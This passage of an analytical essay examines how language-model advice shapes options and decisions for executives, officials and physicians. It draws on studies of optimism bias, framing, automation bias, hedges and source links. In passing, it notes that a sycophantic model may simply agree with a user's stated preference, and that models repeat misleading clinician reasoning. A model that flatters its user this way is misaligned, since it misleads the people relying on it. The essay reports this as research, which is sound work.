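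Missing information may explain some of the optimism. Boing Boing's *Harvard* describes a study in which Charles Wang of Harvard Business School had ChatGPT and DeepSeek, a Chinese model, assess about 5,000 Chinese companies. ChatGPT's price forecasts were 12.5 percent higher than DeepSeek's, and its errors were 13 percent larger. The gap in optimism disappeared when the researchers gave ChatGPT Chinese news, which included unfavourable coverage that was scarce in its training data. An official who pastes in only the sponsor's proposal may create the same problem, because the bad news is in documents she did not supply.

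### How an option gains or loses its place

An optimistic forecast helps an option only if someone is already considering it. The health official in the maternity example never considered a shared rota of midwives because the half-page did not mention one.

In medicine, researchers can measure this by checking whether the correct diagnosis is among those a model suggests. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested how models respond when a request includes a doctor's reasoning. Expert reasoning led models to include the correct diagnosis more often, though partly because they repeated what the doctor had written. Misleading reasoning made them perform worse than with no doctor's input, and they passed on harmful next steps. Adding a statement that the doctor was not confident in her reasoning recovered the lost diagnoses. A model's list of options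 may therefore consist partly of the reader's own ideas, including mistaken ones.

The order of a list could also matter. Ge and colleagues found that conversational models were sensitive to which gamble came first. A hurried reader may similarly take the first option as the recommendation and judge the others against it. This is plausible, but the experiments on executives and officials have not tested it.

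People can also act on a worked-out plan at once. In April 2025, the Trump administration announced tariffs on many countries. Observers worked out the formula behind the rates and found that several chatbots gave the same one when asked how to solve trade deficits. Negotiating with each country is also an option, but it does not immediately produce a list of rates. AlgorithmWatch calls the chatbots' role in the tariffs unprovable, and officials could have reached such a simple formula by themselves. A better-documented example comes from Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, who described trying an AI tool on a pension law. He was astonished by what it offered, "even down to specific wording". A proposal is easier to take forward when its clauses are already drafted.

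Stating an option's risks can remove it from consideration. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models changed their advice from "uncertain" to "no" after reading the chance of failure. But warnings do not always work, as with the tariff formula, which the chatbots had warned was extremely simplistic and risky. Uneven warnings can also mislead. If a briefing on the coast road lists four problems with a sea wall and none with stationing an ambulance in the village, the official may conclude that the ambulance has no drawbacks, when the model has only written less about it.

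Researchers could separate these influences by giving officials the same options while randomly varying the order, the detail of each plan and the risks. They would then record which options each official shortlisted as well as the final choice.

### One model and many organisations

Graham and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that models can narrow the range of views. They had GPT-5.4 answer a survey as individual executives. For executives who had not taken the survey before, the model had a company profile but no record of their opinions, and its answers within a given quarter were only 0.26 times as spread out as the executives' real answers. When the prompt included the executives' earlier answers, the ratio was 0.90.

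The standard deviation of executives' answers within a quarter was about 16.5 points, so a ratio of 0.26 means the model's answers had a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. If both sets of answers follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of real executives are within 16.5 points of their average, and about two-thirds of the model's imitations are within 4.3 points of theirs. Company profiles evidently did little to vary the model's answers.

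An executive could give a model her own past opinions, but that would mainly preserve existing disagreements and would not show her anything she had missed. Agreement is also not a problem when the shared answer is right. The survey measured optimism, not the courses of action people were considering, so it is indirect evidence about options.

AlgorithmWatch fears a similar effect in government. If several officials ask chatbots similar questions, they may get similar answers, and a minister who receives four memos with the same recommendation may mistake them for independent judgements. AlgorithmWatch supports this with academic work on how people rely on AI to think for them, but has not measured the effect in a ministry.

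The main example of the opposite effect comes from Giesswein, an Austrian shoemaker. *When AI Gets a Board Seat* describes a year in which Christian Stadler and Reeves brought AI into its executive team's meetings. According to NBF's *How AI Should Change the Way We Create Strategy*, Stadler interrupted a heated discussion by handing out five pages of suggestions from ChatGPT. Some were mediocre or misjudged, but the executives later told him that this was the coolest thing the tool could have done. Stadler believes it helped because it stopped them from following their usual line of thought. He also argues that AI can introduce options nobody in the room was considering.

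This is an anecdote from one company, told by a researcher who had arranged the intervention. There was no comparison team, and five pages from a consultant, or a short walk, might have broken the routine just as well. NBF does not name a decision that changed as a result. Still, the story shows how a team might use a model to challenge a discussion already under way instead of letting the model set the agenda.

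A model can widen one team's options while narrowing those of its industry. Suppose ten companies each consider three ideas of their own, all different, making 30 in total. If every company adds the same two suggestions from a chatbot, each has five options and the industry has 32. If the two suggestions instead replace two of each company's own ideas, each still has three options, but the industry has only 12. No single board would notice the loss, because the chatbot's suggestions were new to it.

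It is hard to say how often executives use models in this way. ZEW's *Generative AI Reaches the Board Room* describes a survey of around 1,200 German companies, in which about 69 percent of chief executives in the information economy had used generative AI themselves. That figure could include anything from minor writing tasks to decisions about acquisitions. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward Thinking Boards Are Using AI* reports that very few of the directors consulted had made AI part of their board work, though a small group used it to prepare for meetings or test assumptions during discussions.

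Observing boards at work would show more than asking about their use of AI, because observers could record where each option came from and when the board dropped it. AI Strategy Lab's *The Role of AI in Revolutionizing Strategy Formulation and Execution* describes a study in which researchers observed 18 strategy meetings and conducted 78 interviews across seven management boards in three industrial companies.

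### Doctors with a model's advice

Doctors are easier to study because a test case has a known answer. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews several randomised trials, with mixed results. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning. In another, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In a 2026 trial, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or the second opinion, but doctors working with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. In another experiment, systematically biased advice made doctors less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not remove the harm.

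The most detailed recent figures come from Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, a system that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers a question with links to its sources. In the experiment, it used Llama-4 Scout, an open model. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they gave their own answer, then saw CORA's answer and its sources. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could change their own answer.

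The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent after they saw CORA's advice. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Only one of the 46 physicians did worse overall.

The table shows how physicians responded when either the physician or CORA, but not both, had been right at first, grouped by whether the physician thought at least one source supported CORA's answer.

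| | A source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

A source that appears to support a wrong answer therefore seems dangerous, although the lower row contains only 48 decisions. The experiment also did not vary the sources at random, so a physician may have read CORA's sources more generously because she already found its answer convincing.

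Trusting a supported answer was sensible on average. On questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 92.9 percent of the time when most of them saw support in at least one source, and 65.8 percent of the time otherwise. An official who checks that a briefing's links lead to relevant documents is also using a useful but imperfect test, because research agents can cite relevant documents for claims that go beyond the evidence.

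Teaching doctors about AI may not protect them from its bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan between June and August 2025. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that the trial's 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice given to one group. About 70 percent of the participants consulted GPT-4o, and those exposed to the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether it helped, only that it did not fully protect them.

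These experiments mostly study whether people accept or reject advice. In the CORA experiment, the right answer was always among the printed choices, whereas a doctor in a clinic has to think of the diagnosis first. A planning official's task is even harder, because she must think of the options herself and cannot later look up which was best.

### Chatbots in government

Several governments have built chatbots for their own staff. According to AlgorithmWatch, Redbox, a tool for British civil servants, had over 6,000 users and 30,000 messages a week in summer 2025. That is about five messages per user, so the average user was not delegating much work to it. The government was closing Redbox down by October, partly because commercial products had become available to many departments. The justice ministry arranged ChatGPT accounts for 2,500 civil servants. Switzerland has GovGPT, which uses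 Meta's Llama model, and Hamburg has LLMoin.

Chatbots can offer to present information as a cabinet note, a format ministers associate with papers that officials have already discussed and corrected. A chatbot can produce such a note before anyone has discussed or corrected its contents. The usage figures don't show whether this has changed any decision.

AlgorithmWatch also tested how the named source of an argument affects a model's rating of it. The argument was that climate policy should include nuclear power. When the prompt attributed it to an economic institute at the university ETH Zurich, the model rated its strength at 0.78 out of 1. When the prompt attributed the same words to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which has long opposed nuclear power, the rating fell to 0.58. The model's stated reason was that the foundation's history made this position "highly implausible".

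Many people would rate an argument higher if it had persuaded a long-standing opponent, since it may be unusually strong, but the model rated it lower. Doubting the attribution was reasonable, because unexpected quotations are sometimes false and the researchers had in fact switched the names. But that doubt is a reason to check who made the argument, not to lower its rating. In a briefing, this tendency could remove a compromise from the options just when a former opponent has accepted it.

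Official advice may make such effects more common, because some of it encourages civil servants to tell the chatbot about their situation, such as which minister will receive the briefing. In AlgorithmWatch's email test, a prompt with this kind of detail got the opposite verdict on AI regulation. AlgorithmWatch presents these as small tests to illustrate a risk and does not estimate how often it occurs. It also had to invent the prompts, because governments rarely release real ones.

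For military planners, the concern still rests on analogy. Like other decision-makers, they work from briefings under time pressure, and an option dropped early may be impossible to prepare later. But a doctor's response to advice about a skin condition is weak evidence of how a planning staff with its own procedures would treat a model's list of options.

### What colleagues and reviewers can add

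Executives and officials seldom decide alone, so the effects could be smaller than in experiments on individuals. The Nvidia experiment provides some support for this, since discussion with colleagues made executives' forecasts more cautious. But those executives had not consulted ChatGPT first, so we don't know how the groups would have done if everyone had arrived with a chatbot's forecast.

A simple formula shows why that could matter. Suppose each of n people makes a forecast with a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of the group's average is then

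σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If five people's forecasts are averaged and their errors are unrelated, the group's error is 45 percent of one person's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.7 because all five consulted the same model, the group's error is 87 percent of one person's. These figures cover only errors that vary from case to case. If the model makes everyone's forecast $5 too high, averaging removes none of the $5.

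One large trial examined decisions that involve several people in turn. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) compared two policies on language model use for reviewers at the International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading research meeting. In a later survey, 22.5 percent of reviewers under the conservative policy said they had used language models, compared with 91.5 percent under the permissive one. The permissive policy made reviews 5.5 to 7 percent longer but had a negligible effect on final decisions about papers.

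This is reassuring about a well-organised process in which several specialists read the same paper and someone else weighs their reviews, but it is weaker evidence about a ministry. Most reviewers who used models used them to polish their own text, although two-thirds used them to help understand the paper. The possible decisions were also fixed in advance, so no option could be left out. Even if the share of accepted papers stayed the same, different papers could have been accepted.

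Government rules commonly require human oversight without explaining what the person should look for. The British *AI Playbook* tells officials to "review and validate AI outputs", but AlgorithmWatch objects that this assumes the reviewer can tell what the AI contributed. Someone who skims a briefing and approves it has technically satisfied a rule that a human must be involved. The Swiss national centre for AI competence goes further and says officials must be able to justify any decision that rests on a chatbot's results. But an official could meet that requirement by justifying the maternity merger with the benefits in her half-page.

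Senior readers may not notice that an option was missing from the original briefing. A senior official may assume that the analyst weighed the alternatives, and the minister may assume that the senior official did. Each also reads a shorter text than the person before, which makes the omission harder to notice.

Who reviews a briefing also matters. Suppose the county asks a flood engineer to check the first official's briefing on the coast road. She can confirm the estimate for the sea wall and correct the description of the raised roadbed, but still not notice that the briefing ignores ambulances, because she works on flood defence, as the official does. A paramedic from one of the three villages would notice, but nobody has a reason to send him a briefing about a sea wall.

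## What reduces the effects

Most of the remedies researchers have tested involve one reader and one answer, because no county can send every briefing to a paramedic. Some change how the model writes, some add a confidence level to the answer, and others change what the reader does before or after reading it.

Of the simple remedies described earlier, converting probabilities into one standard form made advice more consistent. Asking for accuracy made most models generalise more, and telling readers that an AI had written a summary did not protect their memories. Payment with immediate feedback made people better at rejecting wrong advice, and discussion made executives' forecasts more cautious, but an official reading alone before a meeting has neither that payment and feedback nor anyone to discuss the advice with.

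### Changing how the model summarises

Alessa and colleagues tested 18 ways of correcting a model's output, three for false statements about the news and 15 for summaries. They tested the summary methods on three small models, using the product reviews and broadcast interviews they had used to measure slant.

The simplest method was an awareness prompt, an instruction to avoid framing bias, preserve the original sentiment and not leave out the middle of the source. Another method split the source into three parts, had the model summarise each in about a third of the summary's total length, and combined the results.

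Two methods changed how the model picks words. One multiplied the probability of negative words by 0.3. If "disappointing" had a 40 percent chance of coming next and "acceptable" had a 60 percent chance, the chance of "disappointing" would fall to about 17 percent (0.12 divided by the new total, 0.12 + 0.60). The other, Mirostat, adjusted the randomness after each word so that the text stayed about equally unpredictable.

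The table shows the percentage of summaries whose tone differed from the source, for reviews and then for interviews.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3 8B | Phi-3 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9 / 22.1 | 14.5 / 21.9 | 34.5 / 26.2 |
| Awareness prompt | 24.0 / 20.9 | 15.2 / 21.0 | 25.5 / 24.9 |
| Three separate parts | 20.7 / 29.4 | 15.1 / 26.6 | 22.6 / 27.8 |
| Fewer negative words | 18.9 / 29.6 | 13.6 / 24.9 | 25.0 / 28.9 |
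| Mirostat | 20.0 / 31.2 | 13.8 / 31.3 | 33.2 / 34.3 |

On reviews, all 15 methods helped Phi-3 but made Llama 3.2 worse. Suppressing negative words worked best for Llama 3 8B, with nine fewer changed reviews per 1,000. The awareness prompt reduced changes in the interviews for every model, but only by about one percentage point. A company that wanted to use any of these methods would have to test it on its own model and documents.

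The methods also made summaries favour the opening of the source more often in 89 of the 90 combinations of method, model and type of text. The exception was Mirostat with Phi-3 on reviews. Summarising in three parts raised the average similarity between Llama 3 8B's review summaries and the whole source from 0.84 to 0.91, but the share of summaries that favoured the opening rose from 7.0 to 15.1 percent.

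Five quite different prompts gave Llama 3 8B almost the same rate on reviews, between 21.8 and 22.9 percent, so the increase may come from something they had in common, such as longer summaries, rather than from the instructions themselves. One of the five had the model criticise the coverage of its own draft and then rewrite it, which is close to asking a chatbot what it has left out. This was not consistently better than the one-line awareness prompt.

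These tests measured only the text, so they don't show whether any reader would have decided differently. Suppressing negative words would also be an odd fix for a briefing about risks, because those words often express the warnings.

In one method for checking news, the model tagged each verdict as high or low confidence. Each news item came in a true and a falsified version, and the model succeeded only if it judged both correctly. Random guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time. On news published after the models were trained, tagging raised the success rate from 8 to 29 percent for Phi-3 and from 15 to 23 percent for Llama 3.2, but Llama 3 8B's rate fell from 21 to 19 percent. Llama 3 8B still tagged at least 98 percent of its verdicts as high confidence, so a reader would have learned almost nothing from its tags.

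### Showing readers how sure the model is

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hedges make people more careful. In September 2023, 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, and most of them could see answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Half of these answers were wrong. For one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate that the answer was wrong.

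People who saw first-person hedges got 72.8 percent of the questions right, compared with 63.9 percent for people who saw the same answers without hedges. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. People without AI answers scored 74.2 percent, so first-person hedges offset most, but not all, of the harm from AI answers that were wrong half the time.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people a similar task using answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, and another saw a score for each reasoning step. A third group saw individual words shaded red, with darker shades for words to which the model had assigned a lower probability.

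The table shows how often people in the two experiments gave the same answer as the model.

| What people saw | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| *Kim and colleagues* | | |
| First-person group, answer without a hedge | 92% | 56% |
| First-person group, answer with a hedge | 89% | 48% |
| Impersonal group, answer without a hedge | 95% | 67% |
| Impersonal group, answer with a hedge | 83% | 52% |
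| *Villavicencio and colleagues* | | |
| No uncertainty shown | 83% | 52% |
| Score for the whole answer | 77% | 55% |
| Score for each step | 82% | 52% |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% |

Hedges reduced agreement with wrong answers more than with right ones, although Kim and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory. The scores and shading did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Shaded words made people agree with the model more often overall, and none of the three displays improved accuracy. One likely reason is that the scores came from the model, and models are often confident even when they are wrong.

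Showing a score for each step also made people check less. They opened links for 32 percent of questions, compared with 56 percent when no uncertainty was shown, and searched the web less often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the display was clear enough for people to judge reliability from it alone. If so, they were relying on the model's own scores to find its weak points.

The exact wording of a hedge matters a good deal. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 4 percent of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", and 96 percent relied on one that began "I am certain it's". The share was 52 percent for "I'm pretty sure" and 80 percent for "I'm pretty certain". Some of the gap between those last two could be chance, because all the published shares are multiples of 4 percent, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. The stakes also affect how people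 read a hedge. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which people took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, although the two were equally common. A hedge about a frightening risk may therefore make it sound more likely than the writer intended.

Percentages are not necessarily clearer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight users about labels such as "85%". Some took the number as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

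In a later experiment by the same researchers, 5,151 American adults saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some of the answers were wrong, such as advice to water a snake plant every day. Among people who saw a confidence indicator, accuracy ratings averaged 3.77 out of 5 with high confidence and 3.62 with low confidence. Ratings also averaged 3.77 for right answers and 3.62 for wrong ones. The indicator therefore affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct, and it raised them for wrong answers as well as right ones. Once people learned whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust.

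### Links to sources

A link gives the reader something to check besides the model's own estimate. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and others in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources were associated with less reliance on wrong ones. Warren and colleagues add that people who checked the sources were better at judging when to rely on the answer, though they still accepted some wrong answers.

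Many people don't check the sources linked in an answer. In the 2023 hedging experiment, participants opened a link for about a third of the answers but reported using the linked sources for about two-thirds. One said that if a link's title agreed with the answer, they assumed the answer was right. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they only weakly support the answer. Putting an extract from the source under the answer may help. Warren and colleagues describe earlier research in which people engaged more with evidence they could open on the same page.

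Links are a weaker safeguard against emphasis framing. They usually lead to the passages that the answer used, so the official who asked about the merger would see each benefit confirmed in the proposal. She would have to look at the table of contents to find the chapter on winter travel times.

### Deciding before reading the answer

Designers can also make people think before they see the model's view, which researchers call cognitive forcing. Asking people to decide before they see an AI recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). This takes extra effort, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* points out, and a hurried official may skip the step if nobody enforces it.

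It is less clear whether people make better decisions overall when they commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice. In one of the medical trials described earlier, AI improved diagnosis whether doctors saw its opinion before or after giving their own. The physicians in the CORA experiment all answered first, and they did not adopt 61 of the 171 useful corrections. Committing to an answer may have made some of them stubborn, but the experiment cannot show this because no group saw the advice first.

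Before asking a chatbot for a briefing, an official may find it more useful to list options and risks than to reach a verdict. If she had written down "ambulances" and "winter roads", she could compare the chatbot's half-page with her list. The fault-tree experiments give some reason to expect this to help, since people neglected causes they were not shown. She should leave her preferred option out of the prompt, however, because a sycophantic model may simply agree with it.

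### Two opposed frames

The obvious remedy for equivalence framing is to give both wordings. This takes one extra clause, as in "Ninety-five percent of mothers can reach the hospital within forty minutes, and 5 percent cannot." For emphasis framing, a chatbot could write the best cases for and against the merger and show them side by side.

Competing frames had small effects in the pooled political experiments, which is encouraging for presenting both sides of a question. But in the search experiment by Xu and colleagues, one-sided summaries changed attitudes even though the results on the same page covered both sides, so the two sides would need equal length and prominence. If the effects of the opposing summaries simply added up, their average shifts of 0.25 and −0.27 would nearly cancel, but no group in the experiment read both summaries.

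Two opposed cases would still leave out the shared rota of midwives, and the official might feel better informed after reading both. A useful trial would compare officials who read one case, both cases, or both cases plus a list of other options.

### The cost of general distrust

AI products often display a notice that the AI can make mistakes. People who see the same notice under every answer may stop paying attention to it, and *The Transparency Trap* (2026) warns that some may even take it as a sign of honesty. A notice that does make people more cautious may also lead them to doubt correct answers.

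*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a trial in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated numbers from images with advice from an AI. Some saw a permanent disclaimer, some saw uncertain words highlighted, and some got advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each method reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but people generally did not get better at telling good advice from bad. In another study, cited by Warren and colleagues, highlighting uncertain passages reduced over-reliance but made people reject more correct answers. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) argues that rejecting correct answers can be as harmful as accepting wrong ones.

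In an example with invented numbers, a model gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. A warning lowers the share of right answers that people accept from 90 to 80 percent, and the share of wrong answers they accept from 80 to 50 percent. A selective warning appears on only 20 answers, 10 right and 10 wrong.

| Out of 100 answers (illustration) | No warning | Warning on every answer | Selective warning |
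|---|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 72 | 64 | 71 |
| Right, rejected | 8 | 16 | 9 |
| Wrong, accepted | 16 | 10 | 13 |
| Wrong, rejected | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| Good decisions (right accepted, wrong rejected) | 76 | 74 | 78 |

The warning on every answer keeps people from accepting six wrong answers but leads them to reject eight right ones. The selective warning does better, even though half of the answers it marks are right, because wrong answers are much more common among those it marks than among the rest.

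Whether a general warning helps therefore depends on the model's accuracy, p. Suppose the warning reduces acceptance of wrong answers by g percentage points and of right answers by l points. It increases the number of good decisions only if g(1 − p) is greater than l × p, which means

p < g / (g + l)

In the illustration, g is 30 and l is 10, so the warning helps only if the model is right less than 75 percent of the time. For the hedges that Kim and colleagues tested, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 74 percent for the first-person hedge and 57 percent for the impersonal one. Both figures are rough, but they suggest that adding the same caution to every answer becomes less useful as models improve.

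But the two mistakes may not be equally serious. If accepting a wrong answer does twice as much harm as rejecting a right one, the warning on every answer is worthwhile in the illustration, because it prevents 12 units of harm and causes 8. A county that rejects a correct estimate of the sea wall's lifetime might only have to phone the engineers, while one that accepts a wrong estimate could lose the wall. A warning about mistakes does little about omissions, because it would give the health official no particular reason to ask about the winter roads.
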